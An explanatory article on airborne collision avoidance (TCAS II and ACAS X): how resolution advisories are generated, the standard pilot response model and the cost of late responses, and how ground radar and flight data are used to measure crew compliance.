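# Pilot compliance and response times for TCAS resolution advisories

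## What a resolution advisory asks a crew to do

Airliners, and many business and military transport aircraft, carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence against mid-air collision. It works independently of air traffic control. When another aircraft comes too close, the crew hears and sees a short instruction, called a resolution advisory (RA), to climb, descend, level off or keep the present vertical speed. On most aircraft the RA has no effect until a pilot carries it out, so the protection depends on what the crew does in the next few seconds.

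Ground radar can record those seconds, and researchers in Europe and the United States have used it to measure how many crews follow their RAs, how soon and how strongly. Their published compliance rates differ widely, largely because different studies use different rules to score the same manoeuvre. The definition of non-compliance also varies, since American guidance allows a crew to disregard an RA in one situation where international rules do not.

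ACAS II is the name that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, uses for the general standard, and TCAS II is the equipment that implements it. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, reports that at least 25,000 aircraft worldwide have TCAS II. In Europe, every civil aeroplane that weighs more than 5,700 kg or is authorised to carry more than 19 passengers must have ACAS II. The United States sets a higher threshold for commercial aircraft, at more than 30 seats or 33,000 lb.

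### From transponder reply to alert

TCAS II finds other aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that answer ground radar. It interrogates every transponder within about 14 nautical miles and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and direction. Most transponders also report altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft with no working transponder, and it cannot issue an RA against an aircraft that does not report its altitude.

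Successive replies give the speed at which the two aircraft are closing. An FAA booklet, *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the quantity that drives the alerts. Engineers call it tau, and it approximates the time left until the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment when the two aircraft are nearest to each other:

range tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

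Two jets meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots, for example, are 35 seconds from CPA when they are roughly nine nautical miles apart. TCAS also divides the altitude difference by the rate at which it is shrinking, and the resulting time must be short too before it issues an alert. In a slow overtake, one aircraft can get very close to another without tau ever becoming small, so TCAS also uses fixed distance thresholds. For an RA, these are between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles horizontally and between 600 and 800 ft vertically, depending on altitude.

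The first alert is normally a traffic advisory (TA), which comes 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted CPA. The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and the traffic display shows the other aircraft as an amber circle. A TA calls for no manoeuvre, but the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare for an RA. If the two aircraft keep converging, the RA follows 15 to 35 seconds before CPA, with the shortest times near the ground and the longest above 20,000 ft. If they are closing very fast vertically, an RA can come without a TA first. TCAS issues no RAs below about 1,000 ft above the ground.

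These calculations do not account for clearances or intentions. Gallo and Tillotson (2012), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, an FAA briefing for pilots, point out that some legal traffic situations normally produce RAs, such as an airliner passing 500 ft from a light aircraft flying under visual flight rules. An RA therefore does not prove that anyone has made a mistake.

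### The advisories

Once the other aircraft counts as a threat, the TCAS logic projects that aircraft's path to CPA and models an upward and a downward response for its own aircraft. It selects the direction that gives more vertical separation, unless that would mean crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction gives enough separation (300 to 700 ft, depending on altitude). It then sets the strength of the RA, generally selecting the least disruptive one that still gives the required separation.

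The main advisories in the current version of TCAS II are these:

| Advisory | What the crew hears | What the aircraft must do |
|---|---|---|
| Climb or Descend | "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" | Reach 1,500 ft/min up or down |
| Level Off | "Level off, level off" | Reduce vertical speed to zero |
| Maintain Vertical Speed | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | Keep the present climb or descent, at 1,500 ft/min or more |
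| Monitor Vertical Speed | "Monitor vertical speed" | Change nothing, but stay out of a prohibited range of vertical speeds |
| Increase Climb or Increase Descent | "Increase climb" or "Increase descent" | Steepen to 2,500 ft/min |
| Reversal RA | "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW" | Change direction and reach 1,500 ft/min the other way |

A Monitor Vertical Speed RA is preventive because the aircraft's vertical speed is already safe and the crew only has to keep it that way. Climb, Descend and Level Off RAs are corrective because they require a change of vertical speed, and a failure to respond to one of these shows up clearly on radar. The more demanding RAs, Climb and Descend, made up 37% of the total in the United States when version 7.0 of TCAS II was in general use, according to Gallo and Tillotson.

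TCAS reviews the initial RA continuously until the danger has passed. If the projected separation is too small, because the crew has been slow or the other aircraft has manoeuvred, a subsequent RA can strengthen the instruction, for instance from Climb to Increase Climb, or reverse its direction. If separation is already sufficient before the closest point of approach (CPA), the RA weakens, usually from Climb or Descend to Level Off, so that the aircraft deviates no further from its assigned altitude than necessary. A crew that follows the initial RA correctly but misses the weakening can fly into the path of a third aircraft.

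Level Off can also be the initial RA, typically for an aircraft climbing or descending fast towards another. The crew must stop the climb or descent promptly, not at the next convenient flight level. Older equipment instead issues an "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" advisory, which some pilots misinterpret.

An initial RA may oppose the aircraft's vertical motion, as when the crew of a descending aircraft receives a Climb RA. Analysts call this a rate reversal. It differs from a reversal RA, in which TCAS replaces an earlier instruction with its opposite.

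### In the cockpit

TCAS announces an RA aloud and shows it on the cockpit displays. The threat becomes a red square on the traffic display. On the vertical speed indicator, a green arc marks the vertical speeds that satisfy the RA, and red arcs mark those to avoid. Some aircraft show the same information as a red outline on the attitude display, and the pilot keeps the aircraft's pitch symbol outside it.

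Under the current American guidance, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle if necessary, then uses prompt, positive control and thrust inputs to bring the vertical speed into the green arc. The pitch change is small, about 2 degrees at Mach 0.80, 4 degrees at 250 knots below 10,000 ft, and 5 to 7 degrees on approach below 200 knots. Passengers should feel around a quarter of a g. The logic assumes that the maneuver begins within 5 seconds of an initial RA and within 2.5 seconds of one that strengthens or reverses it. Meanwhile, the other pilot calls out progress, checks the displays and looks for the traffic.

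The FAA warns crews not to manoeuvre more than the RA requires, since a violent manoeuvre can injure people in the cabin and a large one can create a new conflict. If a turn prevents the aircraft from reaching the required climb rate, the crew should stop turning and level the wings.

Gallo and Tillotson told pilots to disengage the autopilot before responding, because most autopilots did not meet the TCAS design criteria. Some Airbus aircraft are an exception because they have a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director and can fly the RA automatically. This function may accelerate the aircraft more gently than a pilot would but start the manoeuvre sooner. The crew monitors the manoeuvre and takes over if the vertical speed is wrong.

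Pilots who are leaving their clearance report "TCAS RA" to the controller as soon as workload allows. Until they do, the controller may well be unaware of the RA. While an RA is active, the aircraft's transponder sends a message to ground radar. Monitoring studies rely on this RA downlink, but Gallo and Tillotson noted that American controllers had no direct indication of it. The encounter ends with the call "Clear of conflict", and the crew returns to its assigned altitude.

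### Two aircraft, opposite directions

If both aircraft have TCAS II, their units must not direct both to climb or both to descend. One unit usually identifies the threat slightly before the other. It chooses a direction and transmits it through its Mode S transponder, which can exchange messages addressed to a single aircraft. The second unit then rules out any RA that conflicts with that choice, so a Climb RA in one cockpit goes with a Descend RA in the other. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same instant, and the one with the higher transponder address then switches.

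Each crew's manoeuvre thus works as intended only if the other crew does not move the same way. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS gave the Tupolev a Climb RA and the Boeing a Descend RA. The controller, unaware of either RA, instructed the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

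To handle such cases, the current version of TCAS II compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the RA and, if one crew is not complying, can reverse the RA of the crew that is. According to EUROCONTROL, it can do this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the initial RA and at least 4 seconds remain before CPA. A crew that has followed its RA may therefore have to change vertical direction late in the encounter because the other crew did not comply.

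Most encounters do not put crews in this position. According to EUROCONTROL's figures, only one of the two aircraft received an RA in 80% of cases, and both did in 16%. In the remaining 4%, the threat had no TCAS, and its pilots could manoeuvre without any coordination.

### The duty to follow, and the exceptions

An RA takes priority over an air traffic control instruction. ICAO's operating procedures, known as PANS-OPS, require pilots to follow an RA immediately even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, and forbid them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. The European Union's rules of the air impose the same duty. The FAA's advice also gives an RA priority over the controller's instructions, as well as over right-of-way and cloud-clearance rules. Once informed of the RA, the controller must not issue instructions that contradict it. To remove one reason to hesitate,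 the FAA also promises not to start enforcement action solely over a TCAS event, provided that the crew had the required training and was complying with its clearance beforehand.

All these rules allow a crew not to follow an RA if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall warnings, windshear warnings and terrain "Pull up" alerts also take priority over RAs. When one of those sounds, TCAS silences its own voice calls and stops issuing RAs until 10 seconds after the warning ends. The captain keeps final authority. ICAO (2022) noted in a letter on ACAS that, under the rules of the air, the pilot-in-command remains responsible for collision avoidance, including manoeuvres based on RAs.

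The American rules differ from the others on traffic that the crew can see. Under AC 120-55C, the FAA advisory circular in force from 2011 to 2024, pilots could choose not to respond to an RA if they had the correct aircraft in sight and could keep safely clear of it. Its replacement keeps the exception for crews that can ensure separation through "definitive visual acquisition" of the aircraft causing the RA. It also warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the RA, that its height is hard to judge by eye, and that it may be about to manoeuvre on an RA of its own. Neither circular is legally binding, and Gallo and Tillotson noted that some American carriers allowed exceptions only for safety.

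PANS-OPS and the European rules contain no such allowance. They treat visual contact as a reason for caution because it can mislead. If a business jet pilot receives a Climb RA, can clearly see the light aircraft below and stays level, that can be acceptable in the United States but is a breach in Europe. Radar records the level track but not whether the pilot saw the other aircraft, so a US non-response rate includes an unknown number of crews who were acting within their guidance.

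### Versions of TCAS II and the arrival of ACAS X

Compliance studies cover three versions of the TCAS II software. Version 6.04a, released in 1993, reduced unnecessary alerts at low altitude and during level-offs. Version 7.0, approved in 1997, filtered out more traffic that would pass well to one side and allowed reversal RAs between two TCAS-equipped aircraft. Version 7.1, standardized in 2008, introduced the Level Off RA and the improved reversal logic. Europe has required 7.1 on all aircraft within its mandate since December 2015. The FAA still permits all three versions, but requires 7.0 or later in the high-altitude airspace where jets cruise at levels 1,000 ft apart.

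ACAS X is the designated successor to TCAS, and ACAS Xa is its variant for airliners. ACAS X replaces fixed rules with a table of best actions that its developers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. Pilots would notice little difference because the advisories are nearly identical, though there should be fewer of them. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* took effect in November 2022, the FAA accepts the system, and Europe has allowed it since March 2025.

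It is harder to tell whether aircraft already fly with ACAS X. EUROCONTROL wrote in April 2025 that some components still needed approval, that the supply of equipment was uncertain and that no one knew when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, a 2026 commentary by Bianco, asserts that commercial aircraft have used it for years, but names no airline or aircraft type. No American rule yet requires its use. After an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, recommended for the first time that the FAA mandate ACAS X, according to The Air Current. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the pilots' union ALPA, says the recommendation covers existing aircraft as well as new ones.

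## The response the logic assumes

TCAS must choose an RA before the pilot responds to it, so it uses a model of the pilot's response. In the model, the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g until its vertical speed satisfies the RA. Achieving the separation that TCAS predicts therefore depends on the real crew responding with roughly the same timing.

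### Choosing an RA by projection

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) illustrates the two steps of the selection. TCAS first projects a climb and a descent for its own aircraft. Each projection includes the 5-second delay, the 0.25 g acceleration and then a steady 1,500 ft/min, and assumes that the other aircraft continues in a straight line at its present vertical speed. The delay affects which direction gives more separation, because an aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/min rises another 125 ft before the modelled pilot reacts to an instruction to descend.

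TCAS then tries several strengths of manoeuvre in the chosen direction, assuming the same delay and acceleration, to find the mildest RA that provides the required separation. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft/min, other traffic will pass below it, and the required separation is 400 ft. Slowing the descent to 500 ft/min is enough. If the traffic were 100 ft higher, the aircraft would have to stop descending, and if it were 200 ft higher, the aircraft would have to climb.

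With version 7.1, the crew would hear "Level off" in the first two cases. According to the FAA, this version changes every corrective RA that would have allowed a slower climb or descent into a Level Off RA before displaying it. The instruction is stronger than the calculation requires, but harder to misunderstand.

If TCAS assumed a slower pilot response, every manoeuvre it projected would be smaller. It would then need to issue stronger or earlier RAs, and earlier RAs would occur in more encounters where the aircraft were going to pass safely anyway. Kuchar and Drumm treat this as a central difficulty of the design, because late alerts can lead to collisions and unnecessary ones can lead pilots to ignore the system.

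The projection also assumes that the aircraft can perform the manoeuvre. Some aircraft cannot climb fast enough at high altitude, or with flaps and landing gear extended. According to the FAA booklet, an installation can block Climb and Increase Climb RAs in those conditions, so TCAS does not select them. TCAS itself blocks Increase Descent RAs below 1,450 ft above the ground and Descend RAs below 1,100 ft.

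### Initial and subsequent RAs

ICAO sets out the full timetable in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, under the name "standard pilot model". The Civil Aviation Authority of Bangladesh's *Surveillance and Collision Avoidance System* (2024) reproduces the text, including changes up to Amendment 92:

| Event | Delay | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Initial RA that requires a change of vertical speed | 5 s | 0.25 g |
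| Reversal RA | 2.5 s | 0.35 g |
| Increase Climb or Increase Descent RA | 2.5 s | 0.35 g |
| Any other change of RA, such as Level Off to Climb or Climb to Level Off | 2.5 s | 0.25 g |
| End of the RA | 2.5 s | 0.25 g |

The shorter delay applies to every subsequent RA, including one that weakens the instruction, but the stronger acceleration applies only to reversals and increases. A change from Level Off to Climb requires more of the crew, yet the modelled pilot still accelerates at 0.25 g. The FAA booklet's shorter description gives the response to subsequent RAs as 0.35 g up to 2,500 ft/min, which fits only Increase Climb and Increase Descent RAs.

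The modelled pilot responds 2.5 seconds after TCAS changes an RA, but never sooner than 5 seconds after the initial RA. If the change comes after 1 second, the pilot therefore manoeuvres at 5 seconds, not 3.5.

In other respects the modelled pilot is ideal, following every RA and never moving the wrong way or overshooting. The pilot adopts the vertical speed that satisfies the RA and is closest to what the aircraft would otherwise have flown. When the RA weakens or ends, the pilot returns to the original vertical speed if any remaining instruction allows it.

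### What a late start costs

The logic assumes that the pilot begins to respond 5 seconds after the RA, with an acceleration of 0.25 g. Since 1 g is 32.174 ft/s², or about 1,930 ft/min per second, 0.25 g changes vertical speed by about 483 ft/min each second. (EUROCONTROL's user guide to its *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool* (2025) gives 1,920.4 for 1 g, an error that barely affects the results.) A level aircraft therefore needs 3.1 seconds of acceleration to reach 1,500 ft/min, which it does 8.1 seconds after the RA.

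At 1,500 ft/min the aircraft covers 25 ft every second. It covers half as much distance while accelerating as it would at full speed, so the acceleration costs it the equivalent of 1.55 seconds. The change of height by CPA is then:

height change (ft) = 25 × (seconds from RA to CPA − delay in seconds − 1.55)

With 25 seconds to the closest point of approach (CPA), a crew that starts on time gains about 461 ft of height, and one that starts 5 seconds late gains about 336 ft. With 15 seconds to CPA, the same crews gain 211 ft and 86 ft. The late start reduces the height gain by 125 ft in both cases, which is 27% of the on-time crew's gain in the longer encounter and 59% in the shorter one.

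The next table shows the formula's results for the nominal RA times in the FAA booklet, alongside TCAS's target separation at CPA.

| Altitude | RA to CPA | Separation sought | Height change, on time | Height change, 5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 15 s | 300 ft | 211 ft | 86 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 20 s | 300 ft | 336 ft | 211 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 350 ft | 461 ft | 336 ft |
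| 10,000–20,000 ft | 30 s | 400 ft | 586 ft | 461 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 35 s | 600 ft | 711 ft | 586 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 35 s | 700 ft | 711 ft | 586 ft |

If two aircraft would otherwise meet at exactly the same height and only one manoeuvres, from level flight, a crew that responds 5 seconds late still achieves the separation that TCAS seeks when the encounter is between 10,000 and 20,000 ft. In the lowest altitude band, even a punctual crew falls short. In every other band, a punctual crew reaches the target but the late crew misses it.

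Many encounters leave more margin, because the aircraft already have some vertical separation or both manoeuvre. A shortfall also does not mean a collision. Analysts count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and only the 86 ft result in the table is within that vertical limit.

A weak response also loses height. A crew that starts on time but pulls half as hard, at 0.125 g, loses only 39 ft compared with the model. If it instead pulls normally but settles at 750 ft/min, it gains 240 ft in 25 seconds rather than 461 ft, a bigger loss than from starting 5 seconds late. Starting early gains 25 ft for every second saved, and a study for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, found automatic responses beneficial when they began within 4 seconds.

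Each second of delay has twice the effect if the aircraft is already moving the wrong way. If a crew climbing at 1,500 ft/min receives a reversal RA calling for a descent at the same rate, each second of delay leaves the aircraft about 50 ft higher than it would otherwise be, because it climbs 25 ft instead of descending 25 ft. With a 2.5-second delay and a 0.35 g maneuver, the change of direction takes 4.4 seconds, and the aircraft reaches its full descent rate 6.9 seconds after the reversal RA. It returns to the height at which it received the RA after 9.4 seconds.

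With 15 seconds to CPA, a crew that reacts in 2.5 seconds is 139 ft below that height at CPA. A crew that takes the 5 seconds the model allows for an initial RA is only 14 ft below it. Version 7.1 can reverse an RA over non-compliance as late as 4 seconds before CPA. A standard pilot then has 1.5 seconds to manoeuvre, enough to move the aircraft about 13 ft from its previous path.

The same doubling applies to a rate reversal. If an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft/min receives a Climb RA 25 seconds before CPA, it will be 220 ft above its starting height at CPA if the crew responds on time, but 30 ft below it if they respond 5 seconds late.

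Subsequent RAs in the same direction are less sensitive to delay. Increasing the vertical rate from 1,500 to 2,500 ft/min takes 1.5 seconds at 0.35 g, and each second of delay reduces the vertical displacement by about 17 ft. When a Climb RA weakens to Level Off, the aircraft climbs another 101 ft before levelling off even with the standard pilot response, and each extra second of delay adds 25 ft.

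### Where the figures came from

The 5-second delay and 0.25 g acceleration are older than TCAS. The FAA used them in tests of its forerunner, the Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS), between April 1979 and July 1980. Adkins, Billmann and colleagues (1981), in *Active Beacon Collision Avoidance Logic Evaluation*, simulated encounters on a computer and recorded how much vertical separation the BCAS commands produced. Their modelled pilot climbed or descended at 1,000 ft/min, rather than the present 1,500 ft/min. In 25 seconds that pilot would climb about 316 ft from level flight, compared with 461 ft at the present rate.

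The simulator could draw the pilot's delay at random from a distribution that ran from 1 to 14 seconds, but Adkins and colleagues generally fixed it at 5 seconds "to reduce additional performance variation". Fixing the delay is a sensible way to isolate faults in an algorithm, since a poor result cannot then come from an unusually slow pilot. It is less clear how the designers settled on 5 seconds.

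Tests exposed a fault in the April 1979 version of the selection logic. When it compared a climb with a descent, it did not allow for the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed. The designers added an acceleration model in August 1979 to correct this.

One set of simulations showed how much a fixed delay matters when the warning is short. An aircraft without BCAS flew a parallel course at 360 knots and then turned sharply towards the BCAS aircraft. In the most extreme turn, the alert came only 9 seconds before CPA, and the modelled pilot waited for 5 of those seconds. The resulting separation was 69 ft, compared with 480 ft when the turn ended at least 35 seconds before CPA.

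The FAA renamed the system TCAS in 1981 and began trying it with airline crews. On Piedmont Airlines flights in 1982, the cockpit displays were out of the pilots' sight, so the roughly 900 hours of recordings could show when RAs occurred but not how crews would respond. In 1983, 13 subject pilots flew with a prototype in an FAA Boeing 727. After a day of ground school, they flew staged encounters with one or two other FAA aircraft and approaches to airports such as Philadelphia or Newark.

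Rehmann (1986), in *Comprehensive Test and Evaluation of the Dalmo Victor TCAS II Industry Prototype*, reports that pilots rated the advisories as timely in 82% of ratings, correct in 84% and necessary in 63%. These ratings support the general timing of the alerts, but they measure opinion rather than reaction time. Some pilots in the trial missed the words "don't" or "limit" before "climb" or "descend" and tried to manoeuvre in the wrong direction, contrary to the response the model assumes. The FAA changed the spoken phrase to "limit vertical rate".

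In a further trial in 1987, Piedmont crews could see the displays and follow the RAs. The trial lasted about 1,200 hours, with a dedicated recorder on board and a questionnaire after each alert. The FAA used it to validate its training guidelines and cockpit procedures. By then, the simulations had used the 5-second delay for at least seven years, so the figure cannot have come from the pilot trials, though they could test it.

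ICAO set up a panel in 1981 to develop international standards. According to *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004), the panel agreed by 1989 that the system would significantly reduce the risk of collision, partly because simulations showed that the logic worked when pilots followed RAs promptly. The panel recommended the first standards for Annex 10 in 1993. In 1997 it recommended that ICAO also standardise the performance of the version 7 logic. The conditions for testing that performance now include the standard pilot model.

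### A test condition that became a limit

In Annex 10, ICAO uses the model to check collision-avoidance logic. Assessors simulate at least 500 random encounters for each of many combinations of altitude, geometry and miss distance. They vary the sensor errors at random but keep the pilot's delay and acceleration fixed. Errors in measured distance, for instance, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 ft.

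Carpenter separates whether the logic works from whether the whole system, pilots included, prevents collisions. For the logic alone, the assumptions "do not need to be realistic". On that reading, 5 seconds is a nominal value for comparing versions of the logic, not an average of real crews' response times or a deliberately slow case that most crews would beat.

Annex 10 makes some allowance for pilots who don't respond as the logic assumes. The text reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Bangladesh requires that performance "shall not degrade abruptly" when the pilots' response varies. It doesn't specify how much degradation is acceptable, so a logic can meet the requirement and still lose 25 ft of separation for every second of delay.

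For pilots, the 5-second delay is a maximum. The FAA expects them to begin the manoeuvre *within* 5 seconds, so a crew that starts after 2 seconds has responded faster than the model assumes. EUROCONTROL's online assessment tool compares real flights with the standard response because that response is "implicit in the collision avoidance algorithms". This is a good reason to measure crews against it, since a slower crew does not get the separation TCAS predicted, but it is not evidence that most crews will meet it.

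Early safety work sometimes assumed that designers were responsible only for what happened when pilots responded ideally. Before version 6.04a, two TCAS-equipped aircraft came close about once a month after one pilot followed an RA and the other followed the controller. The obvious explanation was that one pilot had disobeyed an RA. According to Carpenter, the problem seems to have received serious attention only after analysis showed that aircraft could also come close when both pilots obeyed their RAs.

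### When the real response differs

TCAS recalculates the encounter every second, but for the first 5 seconds of an RA it cannot distinguish a crew that will respond on time from one that will never respond, because both produce the same track. After that, TCAS can compensate for a weak or missing response only by changing the RA.

Version 7.0 introduced one such compensation in response to pilot behaviour. When two TCAS-equipped aircraft were converging vertically from well-separated altitudes, earlier versions often told a descending crew to climb. Pilots did not follow most of these RAs, and when pilots did follow them, controllers found the manoeuvres disruptive. Version 7.0 first tells each crew to limit its vertical speed, which fits the crews' likely plan to level off at adjacent altitudes. If TCAS detects no response, or if either aircraft accelerates towards the other, it strengthens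 the RA.

Radar studies during development suggested that 90% of RAs would need less than 300 ft of vertical movement. When airlines began to use TCAS widely in the early 1990s, crews often climbed or descended much further. The FAA lists changes to the logic, displays and pilot training among the remedies introduced with version 7.0.

The reversal logic still had a more dangerous weakness. Version 7.0 judged whether an RA was still adequate by projecting the aircraft's path as if its own crew were following the RA, even when they were doing the opposite. At Überlingen, the Tupolev had the lower transponder address, so only its TCAS could start a reversal. Kuchar and Drumm explain that this unit kept projecting the climb it had advised, which showed adequate separation until the last few seconds.

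Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have prevented the collision either. Its crew was following the Descend RA, so its TCAS would have correctly predicted a collision. But version 7.0 also required at least 100 ft of vertical separation to reverse an RA, to avoid reversals just as two aircraft crossed in altitude. The two aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other vertically throughout the descent.

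European researchers proposed two changes to correct both faults. TCAS would compare the aircraft's recent vertical movement with the RA and, if they did not match, project the actual vertical speed instead of the modelled response. The 100 ft condition would also be dropped. Kuchar and Drumm concluded that the two changes together would have produced reversals at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

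A revised RA takes time to work. TCAS filters its altitude data, so its estimate of vertical speed lags behind a sudden manoeuvre, and the crew then needs a few seconds to respond. If the situation changes again in the meantime, the response can reduce the separation it was supposed to increase.

An encounter near Boston in April 2005 shows how little time can remain even when the pilot follows the RAs. TCAS issued a Descend RA and the pilot followed it, but the other aircraft, which had no TCAS, began to descend as well. The pilot then followed an Increase Descent RA, and the other aircraft also descended faster. TCAS did not reverse the RA to a climb until essentially the moment the two aircraft passed each other, 0.3 nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

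## How radar data are turned into compliance rates

To score a response, an analyst needs to know which RA the crew received, when it began and how the aircraft's vertical speed then changed. Ground radar usually identifies the RA, but it gives the start time only to within several seconds and only an estimate of vertical speed. Analysts' scoring rules allow for these errors in different ways, so the same manoeuvre can count as compliance under one rule and as a movement in the wrong direction under another.

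### The message from the aircraft

When TCAS issues an RA, it writes a summary into a memory register in the aircraft's Mode S transponder. The summary covers only the latest RA, and a radar must read it before TCAS replaces it or it expires. According to *Analysis of RA Downlink data* (Louyot, 2009), the transponder's reply to the radar's routine interrogation includes a flag showing that an RA report is available. The radar then interrogates the aircraft again during the same antenna turn, reads the register and attaches the contents to its ordinary report of the aircraft's position and altitude.

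The register has two formats. Aircraft with TCAS version 7.0 or later normally use the newer one, while those with version 6.04a or some older transponders use the older one.

| Information in the message | Newer format | Older format |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the RA is corrective or preventive | Yes | No |
| Whether it is a crossing, reversal or increase RA | Yes | No |
| The vertical speed limit | No | Yes |
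| Any restriction received from the other aircraft's TCAS | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the RA has ended | Yes | No |
| Whether there is more than one threat | Yes | No |
| The threat's identity, or its altitude, range and bearing | Yes | No |
| The time at which the RA began | No | No |

Analysts cannot score Monitor Vertical Speed RAs because the newer message omits the vertical speed limit. The message is the same whether the RA forbids climbing faster than 500 ft/min or climbing at all. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, therefore left 144 of their 1,176 European RAs unscored. For Maintain Vertical Speed RAs, they assumed that the required vertical speed was the aircraft's vertical speed when the message arrived.

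In the United States, the older format causes a different problem because it does not separate the various Level Off and "Adjust vertical speed" advisories. About 37% of the recordings used in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) were in this format. This was one reason the study covered only encounters that began with a Climb or Descend RA, about 31% of the total.

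The messages also need a lot of sorting. Louyot collected more than 350,000 of them from six radars in and around France between September 2007 and March 2008, and 96% contained no RA. The rest came from about 880 encounters. In 7% of these, the threat was not another flying aircraft. For instance, some TCAS units were tracking their own aircraft, and others were reacting to transponder tests on the ground. Another 16% were intentional, such as fighters intercepting a civil aircraft. Without this sorting, a study would count some crews as non-compliant for ignoring RAs against aircraft that did not exist.

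### What happens between two sweeps

A radar can collect the message only when its antenna points at the aircraft. The six radars in Louyot's study took between 3.96 and 8.15 seconds to complete a turn. Michalski and Drozdowski's data came every 4 seconds. The interval is about 4.6 seconds for American terminal radars (Olszta and Olson, 2011, *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*).

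The radar timestamps each message to within a second, but the timestamp shows only that the RA was in force at that moment. The RA may have begun at any time since the previous sweep. Overlapping radar coverage reduces this uncertainty somewhat by shortening the interval between messages. In Louyot's data, the interval averaged about five seconds, but fell to three seconds for the quarter of encounters that several radars observed.

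The recorded sequence may also have gaps. TCAS can change an RA every second, and the transponder's register holds only the latest one, so an RA that is issued and replaced between two radar sweeps is not recorded. Even a very short RA can reach the ground if no other RA replaces it, because the transponder keeps the last RA available for 18 seconds after it ends, with a flag showing that it is over.

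Radar cannot show whether an individual crew met the 5-second limit. Suppose an RA first appears on one sweep and the aircraft starts to climb before the next, 4 seconds later. The RA began up to 4 seconds before the first sweep and the climb began up to 4 seconds after it, so the delay was between zero and 8 seconds. The crew may have responded immediately or 3 seconds past the limit. The 2.5-second delay for a subsequent RA is even harder to observe, because the RA can change and the crew can respond correctly between sweeps. Londner and Moss did not try to measure delay or acceleration, which they said would require finer data.

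Uncertainty about when the RA began also affects compliance scores taken at a fixed time. If an analyst counts from the first message, the "8-second" measurement in the European data falls between 8 and 12 seconds after the actual RA. This favours the crew by giving them up to 4 extra seconds to respond.

The delay before the radar receives the first RA message also makes it harder to tell what the aircraft was doing before the RA. At 0.25 g, vertical speed changes by about 2,400 ft/min in 5 seconds, so a quick crew could have completed most of its response before the first message arrived. Londner and Moss therefore measured the aircraft's initial vertical speed 5 seconds before the first message, which is always before the RA because the radar sweeps every 4.6 seconds.

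### Estimating vertical speed

Analysts derive vertical speed from successive altitude reports, which the transponder rounds to the nearest 25 or 100 ft. Over a 4-second sweep, one 100 ft step corresponds to 1,500 ft/min, the rate a Climb RA requires, and one 25 ft step corresponds to 375 ft/min. An aircraft that drifts a few feet across a rounding boundary can therefore appear to climb briskly for one sweep and then level off.

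A correct response also produces little change in altitude at first. If a level aircraft receives a Climb RA and its crew follows the standard response exactly, the aircraft is about 36 ft higher after 8 seconds, although it is already climbing at almost 1,450 ft/min. A transponder that reports in 100 ft steps may show no change. After 12 seconds the aircraft has gained about 136 ft, and the climb is much easier to see.

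Air traffic control systems smooth out the steps with tracking software that estimates a steady path through the reports. This gives controllers a stable display, but the estimate lags when an aircraft suddenly changes its vertical speed, so a prompt response can look late or weak. This error partly offsets the benefit crews get from the late clock. Michalski and Drozdowski applied extra filtering to reduce the effect.

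American researchers process the tracks differently. Londner and Moss fitted the radar reports to a model of how aircraft move and calculated a position for every second. The positions between sweeps are estimates, although the result looks as detailed as a flight recording. No processing can recover a movement that started and stopped between two reports.

Louyot tested how well radar tracks represent an encounter by feeding them into a TCAS simulation. In 57% of encounters, the simulation produced a sequence of RAs that closely matched the real one. In another 25%, it identified the right threat but gave a different type of RA, or only a traffic advisory. The results depended heavily on how the analysts smoothed the tracks, even when they kept every adjustment within the radar's margin of error. Radar therefore describes the overall geometry of most encounters well, but it is often too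 coarse to reproduce TCAS's second-by-second calculations.

### Flight recorders

The aircraft's own recorders avoid most of these problems. Airlines with a flight data monitoring programme download the recordings after each flight and search them for unusual events. According to the IATA/EUROCONTROL guidance *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), most flight data monitoring systems can record an RA, its type and its duration. The data can also show whether the crew responded late or first manoeuvred in the wrong direction, and some aircraft carry a separate TCAS recorder with more detail. An airline can check whether the autopilot was flying the RA and ask the crew what happened.

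Recorders' vertical speed readings sometimes fluctuate between updates. An airline also needs help from the air traffic service to get a full account of an encounter, including the controller's actions and the other aircraft's manoeuvres.

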